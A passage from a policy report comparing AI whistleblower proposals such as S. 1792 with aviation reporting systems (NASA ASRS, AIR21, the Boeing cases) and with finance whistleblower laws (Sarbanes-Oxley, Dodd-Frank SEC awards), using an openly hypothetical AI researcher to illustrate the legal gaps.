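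### Reports to outside evaluators

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, commenting on the October dismissals, knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organisations, and he thought there "probably shouldn't be" one. He explained that California law protects reports to the government or within the company, but not to the press or other private parties. However, an outside evaluator might understand a researcher's finding better than any official, and might already have access to the company.

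He may oppose such a law for the reason he and Arnold gave a year earlier, that an overly broad whistleblower law could let disgruntled employees take valuable technical secrets to a competitor. Unlike a public official, who has legal duties for handling confidential information, a private evaluator has only the duties in its contracts. A legislator would also have to define which organisations count, since anyone can call their group an AI safety evaluator.

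The case for protection is stronger when talking to an evaluator is part of someone's job, as it was for Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for METR. Under at-will employment, a company can assign an employee to answer an evaluator's questions, then lawfully fire her for answers it dislikes. An employee who knows this has good reason to answer briefly and volunteer nothing, which would make the evaluation less useful to the public and to the company's own board.

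A rule that protected only honest answers within a review the company had agreed to would not expose secrets to anyone the company hadn't already given access. But the rule alone would settle few real disputes. OpenAI says the three researchers went outside its procedures, and a court would still have to decide where the agreed review ended.

Existing law does not easily cover reports to evaluators who work inside a company but are not its employees. Section 1102.5 protects reports to "another employee" with authority to investigate. It applies even when making reports is part of an employee's duties, so it would help someone in Korbak's position if he had reported a violation to a manager.

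### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), or S. 1792, with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a companion bill in the House. The bill would protect employees and independent contractors, including former ones, who report any of the following:

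- a security failure that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology
- a violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

Whistleblowers could report a problem to a regulator, the police, the Attorney General, a member of Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with the authority to deal with it. They would need only a reasonable belief that the problem existed. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board, which warned that spies could steal the company's models, might have been a protected disclosure under the clause on security failures.

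Courts have already applied the phrase "substantial and specific danger" in cases about government workers. Teresa Chambers lost her job as chief of the US Park Police after she told The Washington Post that staff shortages were endangering the public. In her case, the federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. The invented researcher has a repeatable test result and a launch date, so she could answer all three questions specifically. A colleague who feared that some future model might escape human control would find them harder to answer. Bullock and Arnold think the bill would probably not protect reports of highly speculative harms.

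The standard is still much easier to meet than California's. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak up, while SB 53 sets such a threshold. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* also prefers the federal bill to SB 53, because it protects more people and more kinds of disclosures.

Under the bill, a worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the US labour department. If the department made no final decision within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The bill borrows its procedure and its contributing-factor test from the law that protects airline workers, which gives them only 90 days to file the initial complaint. The bill allows up to ten years for the lawsuit but doesn't replace the 90-day deadline, so a worker who waited several months for legal advice might lose her claim.

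If she won, she would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. The company could not use a contract to take these rights away, including by requiring her to go to arbitration first. In arbitration, a private decision-maker hears the dispute instead of a judge, usually in a closed hearing, so other employees and the public may never learn what the company did.

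### Where the bill falls short

The clause on dangers has a serious weakness, because a worker would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company had failed to respond appropriately. According to Gitau and colleagues, no comparable federal law imposes this burden, and courts could take years to work out what "appropriately" means. Until then, an employer could cite almost any response as proof that the worker had no protection.

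The invented researcher's company could use this defence, arguing that the executive read her memo, considered it and decided that monitoring would deal with the problem. To win, she might have to persuade a jury that the decision was unreasonable, or at least that she had good grounds to think so. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the words, leaving the standard that already applies to government workers.

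The federal bill's clause on violations covers only federal law, although the states have passed most of the rules for frontier AI. If the researcher reported that her company had broken its safety framework in breach of SB 53, the bill would not count that as a violation, and she would have to rely on the clause on dangers. Gitau and colleagues propose extending the clause on violations to state AI laws and protecting people who report such violations to state officials.

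Sayidali and colleagues criticise the bill for helping mainly after someone has spoken. The bill would stop a company from using a confidentiality agreement to defeat a whistleblower's claim, but the company could still ask staff to sign agreements that appear to forbid reporting. Many employees don't know that such terms are unenforceable. In March 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that sweeping agreements discourage reports even when they are unenforceable. Sayidali and colleagues propose making it illegal to impose such agreements, as a securities rule already does.

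The bill also protects only people whom a company pays. METR's staff work for METR, so the bill would not treat a developer as their employer if it punished them for reporting what they saw. Academics who test models without pay are also unprotected, and a company can close their accounts. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone who has access to a non-public model under a written agreement. This would cover evaluators who blow the whistle, but not an employee who reports a danger to an evaluator.

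The bill doesn't mention equity, so a court would have to decide whether lost shares count as lost pay. The invented researcher earns $400,000 a year in cash, and about $1.5 million of her shares vest each year. If she won her case after a year out of work, double back pay would come to $800,000 on her cash salary alone, or $3.8 million if the court included the shares. Sayidali and colleagues say that one sentence listing the cancellation of equity as a form of retaliation could remove the uncertainty.

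Gitau and colleagues also argue that the bill should forbid retaliation through a worker's immigration status and protect people who help a colleague report or who refuse an order they reasonably believe is illegal. They want it to protect public disclosures when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent and serious. They propose fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue for each violation, because the costs of an ordinary employment case mean little to a company with billions in revenue.

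One of their proposals might work badly in AI safety. They want courts to presume retaliation whenever an employer acts against a worker within 90 days of a protected report, unless the employer proves otherwise. Safety staff report dangers as part of their normal work, so the presumption could apply to almost every dismissal on a safety team. The timing would be better evidence of retaliation if an engineer had reported only one danger in five years. Courts might limit the presumption to reports that go beyond routine work.

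### Support and objections

The bill has attracted more public support than opposition. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists 22 groups that endorsed the bill, including the National Whistleblower Center and the Center for Democracy & Technology. In mid-2025, Bullock and Arnold had seen no substantial resistance from industry. They argued that the bill would burden companies little, because a company can comply by not retaliating. More than a year later, the bill still had not reached a vote.

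The companies' main objection has been that whistleblower laws put trade secrets at risk. This objection is weak against S. 1792, which protects workers who report concerns within the company or to public bodies, but not those who give secrets to a rival or a newspaper. An official could still leak a secret or fail to guard it against hackers, and a spy could use a report on a security weakness, but the government already handles secrets of this kind.

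Employers have a better case when they complain that the bill is too broad. Its definition of AI includes any system that can learn from experience and improve when exposed to data, and it applies to almost any business that pays someone to work. A hospital or bank that uses such a system would have to follow the same rules as OpenAI. The exception for common products with AI inside them, such as word processors, would remove only some of these cases. Limiting the bill to frontier developers would meet this objection, but it would not protect staff who see AI do harm at other employers.

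Supporters of the bill disagree about whether federal law should replace state law. Obernolte, who introduced the House companion bill, has also led efforts to override state AI laws. In December 2025, a coalition of whistleblower groups warned in a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025) that overriding those laws would take away important protections from AI whistleblowers.

### The Great American AI Act

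That disagreement came up again in June 2026 with the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft of a much broader AI law that includes its own whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues judge these protections a step forward, but their praise is more qualified than it is for S. 1792.

For three years, the draft would also override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, including the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). States could keep laws of general application, presumably including Section 1102.5. But that section would be much less useful to AI staff, because it protects reports of lawbreaking and SB 53 creates the duties that a frontier developer is most likely to break. If Congress suspended those duties, the invented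 researcher would again have trouble naming a violation.

New federal duties could fill part of the gap. Companies would have to report incidents to the federal government or risk fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation, Tech Policy Press reported. Section 1102.5 also protects reports about breaches of federal law, so it could cover an employee who reported that a company had broken this duty. But the duty would not help someone whose company had ignored its own safety policy before any incident occurred.

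### The amendment to the defence bill

Also in June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, tried to attach nearly the same protections as S. 1792 to the annual defence bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so it often includes measures that would struggle to get a vote alone. Sayidali and colleagues called this route the proposal's best chance. They said the amendment would extend protection to contractors, but S. 1792 already covered independent contractors.

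The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June lists amendment 6115 from the two senators, which appears to be this one. The Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", along with hundreds of others. This means senators could call it up for debate later, but filing it did not make it part of the bill.

The amendment probably did not survive. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the final text agreed by negotiators from both parties. It said the text came from the version the committee reported on 16 June and the version the House passed on 22 July. Grassley and Coons filed their amendment eight days after the committee reported its version, so their proposal could have reached the final text only if the House had passed similar language or the negotiators had added it.

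Negotiators sometimes add unrelated measures. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has divisions on forests and water projects. The committee's announcement does not mention AI whistleblowers, but it doesn't describe any other provision either, so the omission is weak evidence that the amendment failed. If the amendment did fail, its sponsors have little time left to pass S. 1792, which will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. After that, they would have to reintroduce it.

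## How does aviation get people to report hazards?

American aviation has two separate systems for learning about hazards from its workers. One collects confidential reports of mistakes and hazards, and protects most people who file them from being penalized for what they admit. The other is a law against retaliation, which lets employees fired for reporting a safety violation try to get their jobs back.

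### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 struck a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too soon. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

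The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme in May 1975. But the FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, and it recognised that this role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program", as quoted in AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. So in April 1976 NASA, which studies aviation but does not police it, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System with FAA money.

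### One pilot's report

NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026), an issue of the system's monthly newsletter, reprints a report from a private pilot flying up the California coast. The pilot needed to reach controllers by radio before crossing the airspace around Monterey, but called at least four times without a reply. The pilot then descended to pass beneath the outer part of the zone, turned to stay near land, and strayed about half a mile into the core for about a minute. The pilot admitted losing track of the boundaries, but added that radio reception there had been poor for years and suggested putting a transceiver on a ridge.

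The aircraft was broadcasting its position, so the FAA could have detected the intrusion on its own, but only the pilot could explain how unanswered radio calls had led to it.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the agency handles such a report, which can arrive online or by post. Within five working days, two analysts read it and decide how urgent it is. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. They combine the report with any others about the same event and may phone the reporter to clarify a detail.

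The top of the form is an identification strip with the reporter's name and address and the time NASA received the report. NASA returns the strip to the reporter, erases its own record of those details and later destroys the original report. Reports that the analysts select for closer study go into a public database without names. NASA often removes place names too. Another report in the same newsletter has "ZZZ" in place of an airport's name. The Monterey report kept its place names, presumably because nobody could fix the radio problem without knowing where it was.

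The returned strip lets reporters prove that they reported in time, which the FAA requires before it waives a penalty. It is the only proof, because NASA can no longer tell who reported once it has erased the names.

### When the FAA waives the penalty

An FAA rule forbids the agency to use these reports for enforcement, according to the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*. The FAA may still learn of a violation in some other way, and it may formally find that the pilot broke a rule. But it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

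1. The violation was inadvertent.
2. It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the person is unqualified or incompetent.
3. The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
4. The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

The Monterey pilot would probably meet the first two conditions. A captain who deliberately skipped a check to save time would fail the first, no matter how promptly they reported it.

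Confidentiality also has limits. NASA forwards reports of accidents and crimes to the responsible authorities with the reporter's name attached. The waiver binds only the FAA, so an airline that worked out which of its pilots had made a mistake could still discipline that pilot. Reporters have to rely on NASA's removal of names to protect them from their employers.

### From reports to repairs

When analysts find a hazard in a report, they send an alert to whoever can fix it, such as an airport, an airline or an FAA office. Alert Bulletins cover urgent hazards, and For Your Information notices cover lesser ones. NASA discusses some of both in a monthly call with the FAA and others. Airlines can also learn from the newsletter and the public database, or ask NASA to search the database.

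In 2023 NASA sent a notice about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that the area met official standards, but that it would enlarge the painted X there and move it closer to the runway edge so that crews would not think the pavement was in use. A near miss can lead to a fix without anyone having to identify the crew.

NASA cannot order a fix, however. In the August 2026 newsletter, an air traffic controller described a small aircraft crossing the path of a jet on approach to Teterboro, New Jersey, and begged for a change to the airspace, writing, "Controllers have been screaming about this for years."

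The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days. In June 2026 it received 11,992, and NASA issued 35 alerts, roughly one for every 340 reports. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 5,792 of the reports, flight attendants 2,022 and mechanics only 289. NASA's monthly count doesn't separately list people who design or build aircraft. Anyone may report, but a factory engineer who has broken no rule gains little from a waiver of penalties.

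These volumes are good evidence that aviation workers trust the system, but they are a poor guide to how common each hazard is. People choose what to report, the waiver gives them a special reason to report their own violations, and NASA does not verify the reports. NASA also acknowledges that no one can count the accidents that did not happen. It points instead to changes in practice, such as the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential tasks and conversation at critical stages of a flight. NASA says its reports contributed considerably to the rule.

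### Programmes that the employer joins

Airlines and other aviation companies also run Aviation Safety Action Programs, in which the company, the union and the FAA review employees' reports together. NASA receives some of these reports too. The company hears about problems directly and can act on them quickly, but employees have to trust a process that includes their employer. The involvement of the union and the FAA gives them some reason to trust it.

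The Air Charter Safety Foundation runs a shared reporting programme for smaller operators. Its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* counts 2,079 reports about 1,458 events in 2025. Monthly reports fell from 210 in January to 146 in June. The foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) attributes the fall partly to the season and to better safety, but says that fewer people may have been taking part. A fall in reports is hard to interpret in any reporting system, because it can mean either that work has become safer or that staff have stopped speaking up.

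### AIR21, the law against retaliation

Neither kind of programme can reinstate someone who has lost their job. Aviation workers can seek reinstatement under AIR21, a statute of April 2000, and the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would use the same procedure. The current text, in OSHA's *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century*, protects employees who give their employer or the federal government information about a violation of FAA rules or standards, or of federal aviation safety law. It covers "alleged" violations, so workers need not prove that the company broke a rule. It does not cover a worker who deliberately caused a violation without instructions from the company.

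A worker has 90 days after the retaliation to file a complaint with the labour department, which sends it to the employer and the FAA. The department then has 60 days to investigate under the contributing-factor test used in the UBS case. If it finds reasonable cause to believe the worker, it orders the employer to reinstate her with back pay and damages. Either side may object within 30 days and ask for a hearing before a judge at the department. Appeals go to a review board and then to a federal court, and no jury hears the case at any stage, according to the National Law Review.

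An employer's objection does not suspend the order to reinstate the worker, so in principle she can return to work within months, while the case continues. But Whistleblower Network News argues that a drafting error leaves courts unable to enforce these early orders. The statute's enforcement clauses support that reading, since they mention only final orders. The same campaigners want the president to make OSHA meet the statute's deadlines for investigations.

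### What changed for manufacturers' staff in 2020

AIR21 originally covered airlines and their contractors and subcontractors, according to OSHA's summary (2003). Employees of aircraft makers could not be sure it covered them. One man said the Canadian manufacturer Bombardier had fired him for reporting safety problems on an aircraft under test in Kansas. OSHA first dismissed his complaint because Bombardier was not an airline. The Department of Labor later took up the case, and Bombardier asked a federal court to stop it, according to a department case digest.

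After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in 2020. The Act extended AIR21's whistleblower protections explicitly to employees of companies that hold FAA certificates for designing and producing aircraft, and of their contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. Employees of aircraft manufacturers no longer have to argue that their employer is an airline's contractor in order to be covered.

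Protection may still depend on how far a company has developed its product. *Boeing's autonomous air taxi subsidiary faces a whistleblower lawsuit* (Popa, July 2026) reports a suit against Wisk Aero, which is developing a pilotless air taxi. The suit alleges that Wisk cut FAA-required software testing to meet a deadline, then fired the manager who reported this internally. Whether AIR21 covers a company that is still developing its first aircraft depends on which certificates the company already holds.

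### Fear of retaliation at Boeing

The 2020 law also ordered an outside panel to review safety at manufacturers that certify their own large aircraft on the FAA's behalf, which in practice meant Boeing. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, analysed seven surveys and held more than 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA staff. Its February 2024 report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, made 27 findings.

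Boeing opened a confidential reporting portal called Speak Up in 2019, but employees doubted that it would keep them anonymous and preferred to tell their managers. Managers who set pay, promotions and discipline could also investigate reports from within their own chain of command, and the panel found that this made some employees hesitate to report for fear of retaliation. These findings are compatible, since an employee may trust her own manager but fear a more senior one. The panel could not confirm that Boeing recorded and resolved concerns that staff raised with managers, and people who filed reports did not always learn the outcome.

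More than 1,000 Boeing employees perform work for the FAA, such as approving designs and inspecting parts. Boeing had moved them away from the managers whose work they checked. The panel agreed that this left fewer opportunities for retaliation, but it still saw some in decisions about pay and furloughs. Some of these employees said their managers had treated them differently or changed their assignments after they raised concerns about interference.

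The panel did not estimate how many employees were afraid. Boeing's lawyers had briefed some of them before their interviews, which may have made them more guarded. Still, employees expressed fear after Boeing had introduced a portal, a policy against retaliation and several years of reform. AI companies' published policies are therefore weak evidence that their own staff feel safe.

The panel recommended extending joint reporting with the union and the FAA to every Boeing site, because it had found such an agreement in Washington state but not everywhere. Boeing replied that it had taken important steps but that "there is more work to do", according to ABC 17 News' *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety ‘gaps,’ fear of retaliation*. In September 2024 the FAA accepted all 53 recommendations and said it was tracking each one, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report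 on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). Boeing's current safety chief, Don Ruhmann, says he wants to protect staff who report concerns as production rises, according to *Boeing-Sicherheitschef will Beschäftigte beim Melden von Bedenken schützen*, but it would take another round of interviews to find out whether employees believe him.

### John Barnett

Barnett was a quality manager at the South Carolina factory that builds Boeing's 787. He said he had seen metal shavings that could have cut nearby flight-control wiring, and problems with up to a quarter of the aircraft's oxygen systems. He told his supervisors and, after retiring in 2017, journalists, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Family of Boeing whistleblower settles lawsuit with aircraft maker over his death*.

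Barnett brought a retaliation case under AIR21. Given the 90-day filing deadline, he must have begun it well before the 2020 reform, so the old law did not exclude every manufacturer's employee. The statute gives the labour department 60 days to investigate, but Barnett was still giving evidence to lawyers in March 2024, about seven years after he left Boeing. He died that month before he had finished giving evidence, and the authorities ruled his death a suicide.

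His family sued Boeing, blaming his death on retaliation and harassment by the company. Boeing denied that anything it did or failed to do had contributed. Claims Journal (2025) reported that in September 2025 Boeing agreed to pay at least $50,000 over his death, including $20,000 for legal costs. A wider, confidential settlement covered all remaining claims, including his retaliation case, so the public will probably never learn whether a judge would have found that Boeing retaliated. Boeing said it had reviewed and addressed the issues he raised several years earlier.

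### Sam Salehpour

Salehpour, a Boeing quality engineer, took his concerns to the FAA in January 2024 and made them public that April. He said that workers used excessive force to fit sections of the 787's fuselage together, and that such shortcuts could shorten the aircraft's life and eventually cause it to break apart in flight, according to Fortune (2024) and Rose (2024), in *FAA investigates fresh concerns from Boeing whistleblower about the 787*. Rogelberg (2024), in *Boeing whistleblower says he was told ‘frankly, to shut up’*, reported that Salehpour told a Senate subcommittee he had been raising concerns for three years. Salehpour also said that his supervisors had retaliated.

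Boeing disputes his account. Its engineers said that the 787's carbon-composite skin hardly suffers from the metal fatigue that weakens aluminium aircraft. The company said it had tested the airframe far beyond the stresses of normal service and found no fatigue.

The FAA investigated Salehpour's concerns. His lawyer, Debra Katz, says an investigator told her in December 2024 that the report was finished, and that she understood from the investigator's comments that it supported many of those concerns. In June 2025 she wrote to the agency demanding its release, according to AirlineGeeks' *Lawyer Calls on FAA to Release Report on Boeing 787*. The FAA does not appear to have published it since. Katz's account is second-hand and comes from Salehpour's side, but the FAA could confirm or refute it by releasing the report.

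The FAA's later decisions give mixed evidence about Salehpour's concerns. In July 2026, the agency announced that Boeing could again issue airworthiness certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, after eight months of data showing consistent production quality (FAA, 2026). That is stronger evidence about recent production than about the aircraft Salehpour had in mind. In November, the FAA ordered inspections of 787s because records of some production checks were missing, which raised concern that lightning could ignite a fuel tank (Ryan, *FAA Orders 787 Inspections Over Missing Boeing Records*, 2026). Later that month, the transport department's inspector general opened an audit of how the FAA supervises manufacturers (Focal News, *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit*, 2026).

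### A mistake or a disagreement

Boeing treated another report from the 787 programme very differently. FLYING's *FAA Launches Investigation Into Boeing 787 Production Line* says that in April 2024 the company told the FAA that workers might have skipped required electrical checks where the wings join the fuselage and falsified the records. An employee had reported the problem, and Boeing said it would "celebrate" that person (Rogelberg, 2024). It is unclear whether these checks were among those that led to the inspection order of November 2026.

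Boeing had good reason to look welcoming that month, with Salehpour testifying in the Senate. But accepting the employee's report also required less of management than accepting Salehpour's would have. The employee reported that colleagues had broken a rule Boeing wanted them to follow, and the company could thank the employee while saying that its engineers had found no danger to safety. Salehpour said that Boeing's way of building the aircraft was unsafe, and agreeing with him could have meant slowing production and inspecting aircraft already in service.

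Confidential reporting works well for slips and near misses because the information is useful without the reporter's name, and the people in charge usually want the problem fixed. It would have done little for Salehpour. Boeing already knew what he thought, NASA does not investigate whether a warning is correct, and after three years of argument his colleagues could have recognised an anonymous report as his. He needed a regulator with the power to examine the aircraft and a law to protect his job during the examination.

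The hypothetical AI researcher is in much the same position, because the executive who overruled her knows who wrote the memo. A confidential reporting system for AI incidents could get her test result to other developers, but it could not stop her company from firing her.

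## How do finance's protections and rewards work?

Two federal laws protect Americans who report financial wrongdoing. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 lets employees of listed companies seek their jobs back after retaliation, much as AIR21 does for airline staff. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, someone who gives the SEC, the securities regulator, the information behind a large penalty can receive a reward of up to 30% of the money. Both laws cover reports that an AI company has misled its investors, though neither mentions AI. They matter more to AI researchers now that Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have listed their shares.

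### Enron and the financial crisis

Enron, an energy-trading company, hid debts and losses in partnerships outside its accounts until it collapsed in December 2001. That August, a vice president, Sherron Watkins, had warned the chairman, Kenneth Lay, that the accounting could ruin the company. Enron then asked its outside lawyers about the risks of dismissing an employee who reported improper accounting, and they replied that Texas law did not protect corporate whistleblowers. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in the summer of 2002, intending Section 806 to break what senators called a "corporate code of silence".

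Dodd-Frank followed the 2008 financial crisis. Bernard Madoff's fraud collapsed that December, and the public learned that Harry Markopolos had been warning the SEC about it since 2000. The Senate banking committee recognised that whistleblowers often risk "career suicide" and wanted to reward them amply (Wang, 2026, *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*).

Sayidali and colleagues urge Congress to protect AI whistleblowers before a disaster comparable to those that prompted the financial laws. They say no one had spoken up in those cases, but Watkins had warned Lay and Markopolos had warned the SEC. Lay and the SEC did too little in response, and a law that encourages warnings cannot guarantee that anyone will act on them.

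### How the two laws differ

Section 922 of Dodd-Frank created the reward programme by adding section 21F to an older securities law. The table compares section 21F with section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley.

| Element | Sarbanes-Oxley, section 806 | Dodd-Frank, section 21F |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees of listed companies, their consolidated subsidiaries and their contractors | Any employee who reports to the SEC, even at a private company; outsiders can also earn awards |
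| What they may report | Securities, bank, mail or wire fraud, or a breach of any SEC rule | A possible violation of federal securities law |
| To whom | A supervisor, a colleague with authority to investigate, a federal agency or Congress | The SEC, in writing |
| On what belief | Reasonable belief | Reasonable belief |
| Proof of retaliation | Contributing-factor test | The employer acted "because of" the report |
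| What the worker gets | Job, lost pay with interest, compensation for other harm, legal costs | Job, twice the lost pay with interest, legal costs, and possibly an award |
| Deadline | 180 days to complain to the labour department | Usually six years to sue, and never more than ten |

A consolidated subsidiary is one whose finances appear in the parent company's accounts, according to the statute's text in OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*. Before 2010, some employers argued that their subsidiaries' staff had no protection, but Congress used Dodd-Frank to make clear that staff of consolidated subsidiaries are covered.

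Suppose a dismissed employee earned $300,000 a year and wins her case after two years without work. She would receive $1.2 million in back pay under Dodd-Frank, compared with $600,000 under Sarbanes-Oxley. But Sarbanes-Oxley also provides for "special damages", according to the Department of Labor, and courts have awarded them for distress and damage to workers' reputations. A worker whose reputation was badly damaged might therefore get more under Sarbanes-Oxley.

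Sarbanes-Oxley claims start at the labour department and can move to a federal court after 180 days. Claims under the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would follow the same route. Dodd-Frank claims go straight to court, though courts have let employers hold employees to agreements to arbitrate them. Congress barred employers from forcing Sarbanes-Oxley claims into arbitration.

### Two rulings from the Supreme Court

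Paul Somers was a vice president at Digital Realty Trust, a listed company that owns data centres. He said the company had dismissed him for telling senior managers about suspected violations of securities law. He had not reported them to the SEC. He missed the deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint, so he sued under Dodd-Frank.

Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC. The SEC's rules at the time also protected people who reported only inside their companies, but in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) the Supreme Court unanimously held that the statute's definition controls. Somers had reported only internally, so he had no claim under the act.

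Since the Digital Realty ruling, an employee who is fired after reporting a problem only to her manager can rely on Sarbanes-Oxley alone, and only if her employer is listed. A lawyer would have advised her to write to the SEC first. The SEC received a record number of tips in 2018, and Crowell & Moring's *SEC Whistleblower Office Reports Record Numbers for FY2018* (2018) attributes the increase partly to the ruling. Companies may therefore have lost the chance to hear about some problems before the regulator did.

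Trevor Murray, the UBS analyst, had also complained only inside the bank, but he could sue under Sarbanes-Oxley. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in his favor, holding that workers do not have to prove their employer intended to retaliate. The Second Circuit then threw out his verdict for a second time, and he lost an award of $903,300 and about $1.77 million towards his legal bills, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

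Murray first sued UBS in 2012. The ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported his argument that the Second Circuit's stricter wording of the contributing-factor test would prevent workers from relying on evidence such as the employer's knowledge of the report and the timing of the dismissal. Bloomberg Law's *UBS Settles With Ex-Strategist Who Claimed to Be Whistleblower* (2026) reported that, with another trial in prospect, UBS told a judge in March 2026 that it had reached an agreement in principle with him.

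The 2024 ruling binds courts nationwide, but the stricter wording binds only federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. An AI researcher dismissed in San Francisco would therefore probably face an easier test than Murray did.

### A tip's route through the SEC

A whistleblower who wants an award fills in the SEC's tip form and declares under penalty of perjury that it is true to the best of her knowledge. She can stay anonymous if a lawyer files the form for her, checks her identity and keeps a signed copy, but she must tell the SEC her name before it pays her. Someone who first contacts the agency another way has 30 days to submit the form, as the D.C. Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, explained in a dispute over an award.

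Her information must be original, meaning it comes from her own knowledge or analysis. She must also volunteer it, so she can't wait for the SEC to question her and then claim a reward for her answers. SEC staff decide whether to investigate. If they do, they may ask her to explain a transaction or suggest which documents to demand, but they generally tell her little about their progress.

If the case ends in penalties and repayments of more than $1 million, the SEC posts a notice on its website. The whistleblower then has 90 days to apply for an award, and SEC staff check whether her information contributed to the result. The commissioners make the final decision. In the year to September 2025, they granted awards to 48 people and refused 275, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Some of the people refused had no real connection to the cases.

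A successful applicant receives between 10% and 30% of the money the SEC collects. The agency gives more to someone who provided important information, helped the investigators a great deal or also used her company's internal reporting system. It gives less to someone who took part in the wrongdoing, undermined the internal system or waited too long to report. That same year, it reduced eight awards for delay and four for taking part in the misconduct or profiting from it, but none for undermining an internal system.

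The SEC pays every award from a fund of penalties collected from lawbreakers, so awards do not come out of the money it returns to cheated investors.

### One award in numbers

Suppose the SEC orders a company to pay $15 million and collects $12 million. The whistleblower must receive between $1.2 million and $3.6 million. When the largest possible award is $5 million or less, as it is here, the SEC presumes under its rules that she should get all of it, as long as she did none of the things that normally reduce an award. The SEC can still award less if she gave it only limited help.

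An award of $3.6 million would more than replace the $3 million in unvested shares that the hypothetical researcher might lose by speaking out. To cover her worst-case loss of $5.4 million, an award would require the SEC to collect at least $18 million if it gave her 30%, or $54 million if it gave her 10%. She would also have to wait years for the money while the SEC investigated and considered her application.

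Some awards are much larger. In April 2026 the SEC awarded more than $50 million to someone who helped it early in an investigation of a company that had misled investors about the success of one of its units, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026). Since an award cannot exceed 30% of the money collected, the authorities must have collected, or expected to collect, at least $167 million. In 2025, another whistleblower who had saved SEC staff a great deal of time won an award but received no money because the SEC had not collected any.

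### How many tips, and how much money

The SEC received about 27,000 tips in the year to September 2025, roughly 12,000 of them from two people. More than a quarter alleged market manipulation, and about as many alleged fraud in the sale of securities. Only 11% were about companies' disclosures and accounts, the category that would probably include a false statement about AI safety.

In the year to September 2026, the SEC made 65 awards totaling more than $158 million, according to *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026). That was up from about $60 million in 2025, but below the $255 million of 2024 and the $600 million of 2023.

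By the end of the fiscal year, the average award was about $2.4 million, nearly double the previous year's, although Wang had called the average historically small in Whistleblower Network News in August 2026. The typical whistleblower received much less. Up to August, three people had received almost 90% of the money, and 14 others less than $500,000 each.

Stephen Kohn, who chairs the National Whistleblower Center, told Wang that small awards and "overly technical denials" defeat the programme's purpose, because it takes large sums to bring senior executives forward. He has spent his career representing whistleblowers, which gives him an interest in larger awards, but his point about incentives is reasonable, since an executive with $10 million in unvested shares has little financial reason to risk them for $400,000.

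Awards also depend on how much the SEC wins from companies. The SEC (2026) obtained orders for $1.095 billion in its 2026 fiscal year. If whistleblowers had prompted every case and the agency had collected the full amount, their awards could have totaled at most about $330 million.

### Agreements that discourage reports

The SEC (2011) adopted rules for the programme a year after Dodd-Frank. One of them, Rule 21F-17, forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the agency about a possible securities law violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

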